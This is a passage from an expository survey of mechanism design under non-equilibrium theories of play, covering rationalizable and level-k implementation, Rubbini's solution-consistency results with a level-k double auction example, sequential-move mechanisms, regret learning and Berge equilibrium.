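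The earlier proof of necessity needs a change, because a belief can now lead to a mixture of selected outcomes. A best reply to a belief need not be a best reply to each combination of messages that the belief allows, but Kunimoto and Serrano treat it as one in their proof. For finite mechanisms, we can avoid this step with the standard result that a message is a best reply to some belief over a set of combinations unless a mixture of other messages does strictly better against every combination in the set.

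Let m be rationalizable for player i in θ, and assume the inclusions above. Suppose that in θ′ some mixture did strictly better than m against every combination in S(θ). Against each combination, m leads to some x in F(θ), and the mixture leads to a lottery outside Lᵢ(x, θ′). By the inclusions, this lottery is also outside Lᵢ(x, θ), so the mixture would do strictly better than m in θ too, and m would not be rationalizable there. Hence m is a best reply in θ′ to some belief over S(θ), though possibly not the belief to which it was a best reply in θ. Induction over rounds then gives S(θ) ⊆ S(θ′), and so F(θ) ⊆ F(θ′).

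To show that the condition is nearly sufficient for three or more players, Kunimoto and Serrano let the players elect a "king" whose recommendation the mechanism carries out. Player 1 may believe that player 2 will be king and will generously choose player 1's favourite, while player 2 believes the same of player 3, and so on. Since none of them expects to be king, they can recommend any selected outcome. The proof needs three further assumptions:

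- for each player, some lottery is worse than everything the rule selects in that state;
- the outcomes selected in one state are never all selected in another;
- if the rule selects several outcomes in a state, no one of them is everybody's favourite among these in a different state.

The four-outcome example violates all three, so none of them is necessary.

Jain (2021), in *Rationalizable implementation of social choice correspondences*, independently found a similar necessary condition, r-monotonicity, using a slightly different definition of implementation. These results are useful to a designer who regards all selected outcomes as equally good. In θ, the mechanism above may produce d, although both players prefer a.

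### Level-k players

Rationalizability assumes that players can carry out as many rounds of reasoning as the mechanism requires. In Sefton and Yavaş's experiment, people seemed to manage about four. *Level-k* models limit the number of rounds. They start from an *anchor*, a guess about how people would play on instinct. Each player thinks the others reason one step less, so a level-1 player chooses a best reply to the others' anchors, a level-2 player chooses a best reply to level-1 play, and so on. According to *Mechanism design with level k types* (Kneeland 2017), researchers increasingly use such models to explain why people often depart from equilibrium in unfamiliar laboratory games.

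de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2019), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, apply the model to players with private information. Each player i knows their own *type* tᵢ, which may affect preferences and beliefs, but knows only the probabilities of the others' types. A social choice function f assigns an outcome to each combination of types. It is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if no type expects to gain by pretending to be another when everyone else is honest and f is applied to their reports.

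The designer does not know the players' levels but assumes they lie between 1 and some upper bound K ≥ 2. A mechanism implements f up to level K if best replies exist at each of these levels and every combination of levels leads to the outcome f selects. The anchors need not produce that outcome, because they represent beliefs about other people's instincts, not actual play.

De Clippel and colleagues proved that f must still be incentive compatible when players have mistaken beliefs, whatever the mechanism and even if the designer can choose the anchors. Each type must also strictly prefer honesty to any lie that could change the outcome. An auction with a reserve price can meet this requirement, even though bidders who value the item at less than the reserve do not care which value below the reserve they report.

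The proof considers a level-2 player i who expects level-1 play from the others.

1. Type tᵢ's message is a best reply to level-1 play. Since the mechanism has to work when i is at level 2 and the others are at level 1, this message leads to the outcomes f selects for tᵢ.
2. Type tᵢ could instead send the message that another type tᵢ′ would send at level 2. For the same reason, this leads to the outcomes f selects for tᵢ′. Type tᵢ must therefore like the outcomes for tᵢ at least as much, so f is incentive compatible.
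3. If tᵢ were indifferent, the message of tᵢ′ would also be a level-2 best reply for tᵢ. It would then have to produce the right outcomes for tᵢ, so f would have to treat the two types alike.

If the others are not at level 1, player i's beliefs about their levels are wrong, but i still expects the right outcomes because every combination of levels produces them. Step 3 uses the same logic as the proof that a preference reversal must be strict.

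A very simple mechanism shows that the condition is also sufficient. Players report their types, the mechanism applies f to the reports, and the anchor is honesty. The proof is by induction on the level. A level-1 player expects honest reports, so the only best replies are the truth and lies that never affect the outcome. If this is true at level k, a player at level k + 1 expects reports that have the same effect as honest ones, and so has the same best replies as at level 1. All levels therefore produce the outcome f selects, however large K is. They also send essentially the same reports, so the mechanism does not depend on long chains of reasoning.

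The argument above depends on honesty being the anchor, but another common assumption is that players expect others to choose at random. For continuous functions and players whose preferences depend only on their own, independent types, de Clippel and colleagues give a mechanism that works with any anchor under which no single message has positive probability. Each player reports a type and a number between −1 and 1. The mechanism uses a player's reported type only if that player's number is an integer multiple of everyone else's, and otherwise draws a type at random from the known distribution. A level-1 player expects the others' numbers to be random, so only zero, which is a multiple of every number, will make their own report count. They also expect the mechanism to draw the others' types from the known distribution, so honesty is optimal. It is hard to imagine a real designer using this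 mechanism, but it shows that the result does not require an honest anchor.

Requiring a mechanism to work for every possible anchor is much more demanding. De Clippel and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Saran for the case where players know the state and each player's preferences can vary independently. A social choice function implemented by such a mechanism must then be strategy-proof and satisfy a further condition called strong non-bossiness.

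Incentive compatibility is no longer necessary if the designer would accept either of two functions, f and f′. Suppose two players always prefer what f gives them to anything f′ could give them, f strictly rewards honesty, and f′ is not incentive compatible. In de Clippel and colleagues' mechanism, each player reports a type and names f or f′, and the mechanism uses f′ only if both name it. The anchor is to report honestly and name f. A level-1 player expects the other to name f, so f will be used whichever function they name. A level-2 player who expects the other to name f can also name either, but one who expects f′ has to name f. A player at any level may therefore name either function, and both functions can occur. Players have no reason to lie to exploit f′, because they name it only when certain that it will not be used.

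The theorem for functions also requires the same outcome at every combination of levels. Vincent Crawford's work on bilateral trade shows that the theorem would no longer hold if the designer knew that all players had the same level.

de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2021), in *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design*, found that requiring outcomes to change only slightly when the model is slightly wrong adds almost nothing to the conditions for level-k implementation. The corresponding requirement for equilibrium implementation is very demanding.

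### Rationalizability with private information

*Interim correlated rationalizability* extends the deletion of messages to players with private types. Every type starts with all its messages. In each round, a type keeps a message only if the message is a best reply to some belief that is consistent with the type's beliefs about the others' types and in which those types send only messages they still have. "Correlated" means that a player may believe the others' messages are connected with one another or with facts that nobody observes.

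*Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* reports that incentive compatibility is again necessary for functions. The proof for level-2 players also applies here. Any surviving message of type tᵢ leads to the outcomes f selects for tᵢ, and copying a surviving message of tᵢ′ leads to the outcomes f selects for tᵢ′. Since tᵢ's own message is a best reply to some belief, tᵢ cannot prefer the outcomes for tᵢ′.

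Ruling out unwanted outcomes also requires a monotonicity condition. In *Interim rationalizable implementation of functions*, Kunimoto, Saran and Serrano (2023) showed that the condition used in earlier work, interim rationalizable monotonicity, is stronger than necessary, and proposed a weaker version that is necessary and almost sufficient. A weaker condition can be enough partly because different types of a player may hold different beliefs about how the others play. In an equilibrium, all types of a player face the same strategies, so an objection open to one type is open to all of them, and it must not attract any of them when everyone is supposed to be honest. Without equilibrium, a type can justify its message with a belief that the player's other types do not share.

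Some functions are therefore implementable in rationalizable strategies but not in Bayesian equilibrium, the version of Nash equilibrium for players with private types. The reason, according to Kunimoto and colleagues, is that the mechanism may have no equilibria, even in mixed strategies. Any equilibrium it did have would give the right outcome, because every equilibrium message is rationalizable and all rationalizable messages give the right outcome.

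In *Strategically Robust Implementation*, Jain, Lombardi and Penta (2024) see this as a weakness. A designer may choose a permissive theory of play so that the mechanism still works if a more specific theory turns out to be right. But if the mechanism has no solution under the more specific theory, the designer cannot predict what players will do. Jain and colleagues therefore also require that, if players expect only some selection of the rationalizable messages, each selected message is still a best reply to some belief about that selection. A selection of one message per type is then an equilibrium, so the mechanism also works for players who predict each other correctly.

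The stronger requirement lets Jain and colleagues give an exact condition, *iterative interim monotonicity*, stated entirely in terms of preference reversals. Earlier results for both rationalizability and Bayesian equilibrium had needed extra assumptions about preferences or outcomes.

A designer may also not know what players believe about each other's types. Kunimoto and Saran (2020) require every rationalizable outcome to be right whatever those beliefs are, and give a condition, *weak robust monotonicity*, that is necessary and almost sufficient for this.

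*Rationalizable Incentives* (Kunimoto, Saran and Serrano, 2025) replaces incentive compatibility with a much weaker *setwise* version for rules that allow several functions. This version can use different functions allowed by the rule to provide incentives. The paper obtains efficient outcomes in many settings where equilibrium implementation fails, including bilateral trade. Players always have a best reply in all its mechanisms, so these results do not rely on integer games.

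## Conditions placed on the solution concept itself, 2023 to 2026

Level-k players and rationalizable players can both be wrong about what others will do. Even so, a designer can implement a social choice function with either only if the function is Bayesian incentive compatible, meaning that no type gains by imitating another. In the 2024 version of *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, Giacomo Rubbini looked for what the two theories have in common. He started from incentive compatibility and worked out which solution concepts impose it, whereas most of the field fixes a solution concept and works out which rules it can implement.

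### A solution for every type

With private types, a strategy profile σ specifies a message for every type tᵢ of every player i. Vᵢ(tᵢ′ | tᵢ, σ) is type tᵢ's expected utility, given tᵢ's beliefs about the others' types, from sending the message that σ prescribes for tᵢ′ while the other players follow σ. Vᵢ(tᵢ′ | tᵢ, f) is tᵢ's expected utility if the function f treats player i as type tᵢ′ and everyone else as their true type. The function f is incentive compatible if Vᵢ(tᵢ | tᵢ, f) ≥ Vᵢ(tᵢ′ | tᵢ, f) for every player i and all types tᵢ and tᵢ′.

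A solution concept is *weakly solution consistent* if, in every mechanism that has a solution, there is for each player i and type tᵢ a solution σ such that

Vᵢ(tᵢ | tᵢ, σ) ≥ Vᵢ(tᵢ′ | tᵢ, σ) for every other type tᵢ′.

Different types may rely on different solutions. This is much less demanding than a single solution in which nobody wants to imitate anybody.

Rubbini's main theorem is that, for any mechanism that fully implements a function f, the solution concept passes the test above if and only if f is incentive compatible.

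1. Every solution σ of the mechanism produces f, so Vᵢ(tᵢ′ | tᵢ, σ) = Vᵢ(tᵢ′ | tᵢ, f) for all types and all solutions.
2. Suppose the concept passes the test. Take any type tᵢ and the solution in which it has no wish to imitate another type. By line 1, the same inequality holds for f. Since this works for every type, f is incentive compatible.
3. Conversely, if f is incentive compatible, line 1 gives the inequality for every solution, and a mechanism that implements f has at least one.

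Given full implementation, the test and incentive compatibility are almost the same inequality, so the theorem would be of little use if we had to find the solutions of every mechanism before applying it. Rubbini also gives a sufficient condition that we can check from how a solution concept describes players' reasoning, without finding those solutions.

### Expectations and responses

Rubbini splits a solution concept into two parts. A *theory of expectations* lists what players might expect of each other in a given mechanism. An expectation profile e contains, for each type tᵢ of each player i, a possibly wrong prediction eᵢ(tᵢ) of the other players' strategies. A *theory of response* lists the strategy profiles that players might choose given e. The solutions of the mechanism are the strategy profiles that can result from some e permitted by the theory of expectations.

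The concept is *solution consistent* if it has two properties:

1. Players choose best replies to their expectations.
2. For each player i and type tᵢ, there is a permitted e and a response σ to it such that σᵢ and eᵢ(tᵢ) together form a solution.

Part 2 combines what player i does with what tᵢ expects the others to do. The solution concept must allow this combination, though perhaps with the players holding different expectations from those in e.

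These properties imply weak solution consistency. By part 1, σᵢ(tᵢ) is at least as good for tᵢ as any other message when the others play eᵢ(tᵢ), so it is at least as good as the message of any other type. By part 2, σᵢ and eᵢ(tᵢ) form a solution, which is the one that weak solution consistency requires for tᵢ.

Rubbini shows that it is roughly enough for the argument that each type is rational, knows which types the others may have, and knows that it could pass for another type. The argument does not require common knowledge of rationality.

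But the argument assumes that a message that is best among all messages is also best among those a player's own types use. This can fail if choices depend on the menu. In the support group, a member picked pizza from four lunches but would have picked salad from just salad and pizza. Rubbini therefore extends the result only to players whose choice never changes when they lose options they would not have chosen.

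If every best reply counts as a possible response, each type must also strictly prefer honesty to any lie that changes the outcome, for the same reason as in the level-k theorem. Rubbini states this result without assuming solution consistency, but the argument needs that assumption. Without it, a type could be indifferent given what the others actually do, yet strictly prefer its own message given what it expects them to do.

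### A double auction with level-k traders

Rubbini illustrates the theory with an example from Vincent Crawford. A seller has an item that is worth c to the seller and v to a buyer. Each knows only their own value, and the two values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The seller submits an ask a and the buyer submits a bid b. If b ≥ a, they trade at the average of a and b. The anchor, which describes instinctive play, is to name a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

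A level-1 buyer who bids b therefore expects to gain

∫₀ᵇ (v − (a + b)/2) da = vb − ¾b²,

which is largest at b = 2v/3. The same calculation for a level-1 seller gives an ask of 2c/3 + 1/3. Two level-1 players trade if v ≥ c + 1/2, at a price of (2v + 2c + 1)/6.

If the designer knows that both players are at level 1, the auction fully implements this function, even though it is not incentive compatible. A buyer with v = 0.5 bids 1/3 and almost never trades, because no seller asks for less than 1/3. If this buyer imitated one with v = 0.75 and bid 0.5, they would trade whenever c ≤ 0.25, at an average price of about 0.458, and gain about 0.01 on average instead of zero. The buyer still bids 1/3 because a level-1 buyer expects asks to start at 0, and so expects an average gain of 0.083 from bidding 1/3 but only 0.063 from bidding 0.5.

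When the maximum level is 1, solution consistency fails. The buyer bids 2v/3, expecting a random ask, but no solution contains a seller who asks at random. Weak solution consistency also fails, because the auction has only one solution, and in that solution the buyer with v = 0.5 would gain by imitating another type.

Now suppose that each player may be at level 1 or level 2. A level-2 buyer expects the asks of a level-1 seller, which are uniform between 1/3 and 1. The best reply is to bid 2v/3 + 1/9 if v ≥ 1/3. A buyer with a lower value cannot gain from trade and may as well bid v. A level-2 seller expects bids that are uniform between 0 and 2/3, and asks for 2c/3 + 2/9 if c ≤ 2/3. A seller with a higher value may as well ask for c. (The paper gives the range for the first formula as c ≥ 1/3 and has sellers below it ask for c. This must be a slip, since a seller with c = 0 would then ask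 for 0 and expect to earn 0.17, while an ask of 2/9 earns 0.22.)

The higher maximum restores solution consistency. A level-2 buyer expects to meet a level-1 seller, and such a meeting is one of the solutions. The same is true for a level-2 seller. Raising the maximum further changes nothing, because the condition requires only one suitable expectation for each type.

However, the auction no longer implements a function. The table below shows what happens when v = 0.8 and c = 0.4.

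| | Level-1 seller asks 0.600 | Level-2 seller asks 0.489 |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 buyer bids 0.533 | No trade | Trade at 0.511 |
| Level-2 buyer bids 0.644 | Trade at 0.622 | Trade at 0.567 |

The theorem implies that once both levels are possible, no mechanism can implement the function that two level-1 players produced, because that function is not incentive compatible.

The theorem also extends older results about incentive compatibility to all weakly solution consistent concepts. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a function that always gives the item to whoever values it more, and never leaves anyone worse off than without trade, cannot be incentive compatible unless an outsider contributes money. Rubbini concludes that no mechanism can fully implement such a function without outside money, whether players use equilibrium or merely rationalizable strategies.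 The revenue equivalence theorem also carries over, so under standard assumptions, two auctions that allocate an item identically raise the same revenue, apart from a constant.

### Testing other theories of play

In a Bayesian equilibrium, each player correctly anticipates the others' strategies. Player i's strategy, combined with the strategies i expects the others to use, is therefore the equilibrium itself. Since that equilibrium is a solution, Bayesian equilibrium is solution consistent.

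Under interim correlated rationalizability, suppose player i deviates from any rationalizable profile σ by switching to a best reply to the others' strategies. Those strategies are rationalizable, so the reply is too. Player i's new strategy and expectation then form another rationalizable profile, as part 2 requires. This argument works only if a best reply exists, and in integer games a player may not have one.

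Rubbini applies the same reasoning to a variant called Δ-rationalizability, in which players' beliefs about each other's strategies must come from a specified set. In one example, two players each choose A, B or C. If both choose A, each gets 2. If only one does, both lose 2. In the remaining cases, one player wins 1 from the other. The only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to choose A. But if the specified set rules out any belief that the other player might choose A, then A is a bad choice for both, and the theory predicts only B and C. A theory of play can therefore exclude such an equilibrium and still make incentive compatibility necessary in games with private types, as long as the specified set lets each player expect some rationalizable strategy from the others.

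*Cursed equilibrium*, which Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005, fails the test. Cursed players correctly predict how often others send each message, but underestimate how much the message depends on the sender's type. A version of Rubbini's example has two players, each of type 1 or −1 with equal probability. A player who chooses B gets 0. A player who chooses A gets their own type if the other also chooses A, and their own type plus three times the other's type if the other chooses B.

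Suppose players give half their weight to the truth and half to the belief that choices are unrelated to types. In the only cursed equilibrium, type 1 chooses A and type −1 chooses B. Type 1's payoff is then 1 or 1 − 3 = −2 with equal probability, an average of −0.5, and it would do better by imitating type −1. But if choices were unrelated to types, A would be worth 1 on average, so type 1 values A at (−0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.25 and chooses it. Because type 1 misjudges the value of A, the mechanism implements a function that is not incentive compatible.

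Misjudging the link between the others' messages and types does no harm if players care only about their own type and the outcome, because the link then has no effect on anyone's payoff.

Rubbini also considers players who think that others' tastes resemble their own. He claims that if players believe everyone's tastes are identical, Maskin's canonical mechanism can implement any function, given three or more players and suitable preferences. The proof is not convincing, because the players in it announce everyone's true type. Players with such beliefs would report their own type for everyone, so their announcements would conflict whenever their types differed.

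### Rules that allow several functions

If the designer accepts any function in a set F, different solutions of a mechanism can produce different functions, so line 1 of the proof no longer holds. Weak solution consistency then implies only that, for each player i and type tᵢ, F contains some function under which tᵢ cannot gain by imitating another type. The designer can use one function to deter the buyer from misreporting and another to deter the seller, as long as each expects the function that deters them.

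Solution consistency gives a slightly stronger result when a player's expectations do not depend on their type, as in level-k models. A single function must then give all types of player i an incentive to be honest, but different functions may do so for other players. Kneeland had already used this flexibility to implement, for level-k players, a set of efficient trading rules that never leave anyone worse off. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not rule this out, because no single function in the set has to give every player an incentive to be honest.

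For every function in F to be incentive compatible, the solution concept must be *totally* solution consistent, meaning that in every solution σ, no type would gain by sending the message σ prescribes for another type of the same player. Total consistency is very close to Bayesian equilibrium, but it compares a type's message only with those that the same player's other types send in σ. The level-k model is not totally consistent even with a maximum level of 2, because the buyer with v = 0.5 still wants to imitate another type when both players are at level 1.

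Allowing several functions does not always help. Suppose an auctioneer wants to charge winners exactly what the item is worth to them, without excluding bidders with low values. A bidder who values the item at 100 then gains nothing by reporting 100. If a report of 60 would win half the time, the bidder gains 0.5 × (100 − 60) = 20 on average by reporting 60 instead. Every function in F charges winners their full reported value, so none of them would keep this bidder honest.

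### Asking players for their types

The *revelation principle* for Bayesian equilibrium combines two claims about partial implementation: that the designer can simply ask players for their types, and that the function must then be incentive compatible. Rubbini (2024), in *The Revelation Principle without Rational Expectations*, shows that these claims depend on different properties of the solution concept. The designer can rely on direct questions if three changes to a mechanism never destroy a solution:

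- giving messages new names;
- adding copies of messages, so that different types can send different ones;
- removing messages that nobody sends in that solution.

Cursed equilibrium has all three properties, so direct questions are enough, although incentive compatibility is not necessary. Rationalizability lacks the third, as the following mechanism shows.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | a | b | b |
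| D | b | c | c |

The column player is indifferent among all outcomes. The row player gets 0 from b, 1 from c, and a payoff from a equal to their type, which is 1 or −1. Type −1 always does better with D, but type 1 can justify U by expecting L. If the column player chooses M or R, the outcome is b for type 1 and c for type −1. The column player doesn't send L in this case, but if L were unavailable, U would be worse than D for both types. The designer cannot get b for type 1 and c for type −1 by asking the row player for their type, because both types would report −1.

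The function in this example is not incentive compatible, so partial implementation with rationalizable players can achieve more than full implementation. But Rubbini warns against a common defence of partial implementation, that the designer can tell players which solution to follow. If the players know which solution the designer intends, they also know which outcomes to expect, and incentive compatibility becomes necessary again.

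### When moving in turn makes a difference

An auctioneer can collect sealed bids or raise the price step by step. In *Mechanism Design with Sequential-Move Games*, Xiong (2024) studied under which solution concepts such a choice affects what a designer can achieve. Xiong considered partial implementation, so the answer does not conflict with the work of Moore and Repullo, who used stages to remove unwanted equilibria.

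Consider three ways to compare honesty with a lie, given all the types that the other players might have:

- In Bayesian equilibrium, the average result of honesty must be at least as good as the average result of the lie.
- In *max-min equilibrium*, where players judge strategies by their worst case, the worst result of honesty must be at least as good as the worst result of the lie.
- Under *obvious dominance*, which Li proposed in 2017, the worst result of honesty must be at least as good as the best result of the lie.

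When players move in turn, a player can learn something about the others' types from earlier moves, so the comparison only has to favour honesty within each group of types that may remain. If honesty has the better average result in every group, it also has the better average overall, and the same is true of the worst result. But honesty can be obviously better within every group without being obviously better overall, because the best result of a lie in one group can exceed the worst result of honesty in another.

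For example, suppose a bidder values an item at 5 and the others value it at anything from 1 to 10. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an honest bid may gain nothing, while a bid of 7 could gain 4 if the others bid 1. Honesty is therefore not obviously dominant. In an auction where the price rises until one bidder remains, the same bidder gains nothing by leaving at a price of 3 and cannot do worse by staying until 5. Once the price reaches 5, staying longer cannot gain anything.

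Xiong identifies a property called *additivity* and proves that, for additive concepts, sequential games can implement exactly the same functions as simultaneous ones. Max-min equilibrium, weak dominance and perfect Bayesian equilibrium are additive. Obvious dominance is not, but it has another property, *monotonicity*. For a monotonic concept and a given function, we can use the players' preferences to construct an *operator*, which represents the gradual disclosure of types by dividing each set of types that are still possible into smaller sets. A sequential game can implement the function exactly when repeated use of this operator eventually reveals everyone's type.

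Under forward induction, players in a sequential game try to explain a surprising move as part of a rational plan. Restricting their beliefs may rule out one explanation, and the explanation they adopt instead may lead to a path of play that the theory previously excluded. A mechanism that works without any restriction could then fail when players hold particular beliefs. *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward‐Induction Reasoning* (2026) proves that this cannot happen if the restrictions concern only players' initial beliefs about types, because such restrictions can only narrow the set of predicted paths. "Monotonicity" here refers to this narrowing, not to Maskin's condition or Xiong's.

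### Players who learn from regret

Players may also settle into a pattern without reasoning about each other. In 2000, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied players who repeat a game and tend to switch to choices they regret not having made. Over time, the frequencies of play approach the set of *correlated equilibria*. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over message profiles such that, when a profile is drawn and each player learns only their own message, no player can gain by sending a different one.

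Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so a designer has more unwanted equilibria to exclude when implementing in correlated rather than Nash equilibrium. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* shows that Maskin monotonicity is still necessary and sufficient for implementation if players know the state and the designer can use lotteries and payments. Its mechanism is finite and works for two or more players.

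Each player makes a claim about the state and separately reports everyone's preferences. A player pays a large fine if the preferences another player reports as their own challenge the claim. This fine does not deter false claims that only the player making them would challenge, so the mechanism also fines players if the preferences that others report for them would challenge their claim. In a simulation, a buyer and a seller who followed a regret-based rule reached the right outcomes without knowing each other's preferences.

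### Players who act for each other

In all these theories, players pursue their own interests, but in a *Berge equilibrium* they act in each other's interests, so if player i's message stays fixed, the other players cannot change theirs to produce an outcome that i prefers. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leads both players to cooperate. The inclusion test still works, but player i's set now contains the outcomes that the others can reach while i's message stays fixed.

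*The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* shows that this makes a designer's task harder. Consider a rule that selects the favourite outcomes of players 2 and 3. A mechanism can implement it in Nash equilibrium by letting player 1 name one of the other two as "king", who then chooses the outcome. Suppose the players have these rankings:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | a, b, c | b, c, a |

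The rule selects both a and b, so a mechanism that implemented it in Berge equilibrium would have one equilibrium with outcome a and another with outcome b. Suppose players 1 and 2 play their parts of the equilibrium for b, and player 3 plays their part of the equilibrium for a. Player 1 ranks b last, and the others cannot obtain anything better for player 1, so the outcome must be b. Player 3 ranks a last, so by the same argument the outcome must be a. This is a contradiction, so no such mechanism exists.

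The main theorem is that, if all strict rankings are possible, any efficient rule that a mechanism can implement in Berge equilibrium is dictatorial. Efficient here means only that the rule never selects an outcome when there is another that everyone prefers. The proof combines parts of different equilibria in the same way.

1. Suppose there is no dictator. For each player i, the rule then selects some outcome xⁱ in some state θⁱ where i does not rank it first. Let each player i play their part of the equilibrium for xⁱ, and call the resulting outcome w. In θⁱ, player i likes w no better than xⁱ.
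2. No single outcome d can be better than xⁱ for every player i, each judging by their ranking in θⁱ. Otherwise, consider a state in which each player ranks everything they preferred to xⁱ at the top, then w, then the rest. The combined messages are a Berge equilibrium there, so the rule must select w. But everyone prefers d, so the rule is not efficient.
3. For each player, choose an outcome they preferred to xⁱ. By step 2, these cannot all be the same. Suppose there are three players and the outcomes are a, b and c respectively. Take a state θ in which player 1 ranks c, b, a, player 2 ranks a, c, b, and player 3 ranks b, a, c, with everything else below.
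4. By efficiency, the rule selects a, b or c in θ. If it selects a, then players 1 and 3 prefer b to a, and player 2 preferred b to x². We can now repeat step 2 with a and θ for players 1 and 3, and x² and θ² for player 2. Outcome b is better for everyone, a contradiction. The cases of b and c are similar, and a longer cycle covers any number of players.

The paper also gives an exact condition for Berge implementation. The first three parts are those of condition μ, with sets that describe what the other players can do for a given player. The fourth part extends condition μ2's requirement of a common outcome from two players to any number.

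The fourth part is necessary because the designer cannot tell who has deviated. If two players announce one state and the third announces another, a Nash mechanism can treat the third as the one who deviated. Under Berge equilibrium, however, the first two might have changed their messages together to help the third.

Sets that satisfy the new condition also satisfy condition μ, so any rule that is implementable in Berge equilibrium is also Nash implementable. The converse fails with three or more players, where the king-maker rule is Nash implementable but not Berge implementable. With two players, the same rules are implementable in both senses, because letting each player choose the other's message turns a mechanism for one equilibrium into a mechanism for the other.

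This suggests that the difficulty comes from joint deviations as well as altruism. A Berge equilibrium must withstand deviations by all of a player's opponents at once, whereas a Nash equilibrium must withstand only deviations by one player at a time. With two players this difference disappears, and altruism alone does not reduce what the designer can achieve.

The negative result also depends on how many preferences are possible. In a marriage market where everyone ranks staying single last, the outcome in which everyone stays single can belong to every player's set, so the rule that selects the stable matchings is implementable in Berge equilibrium.
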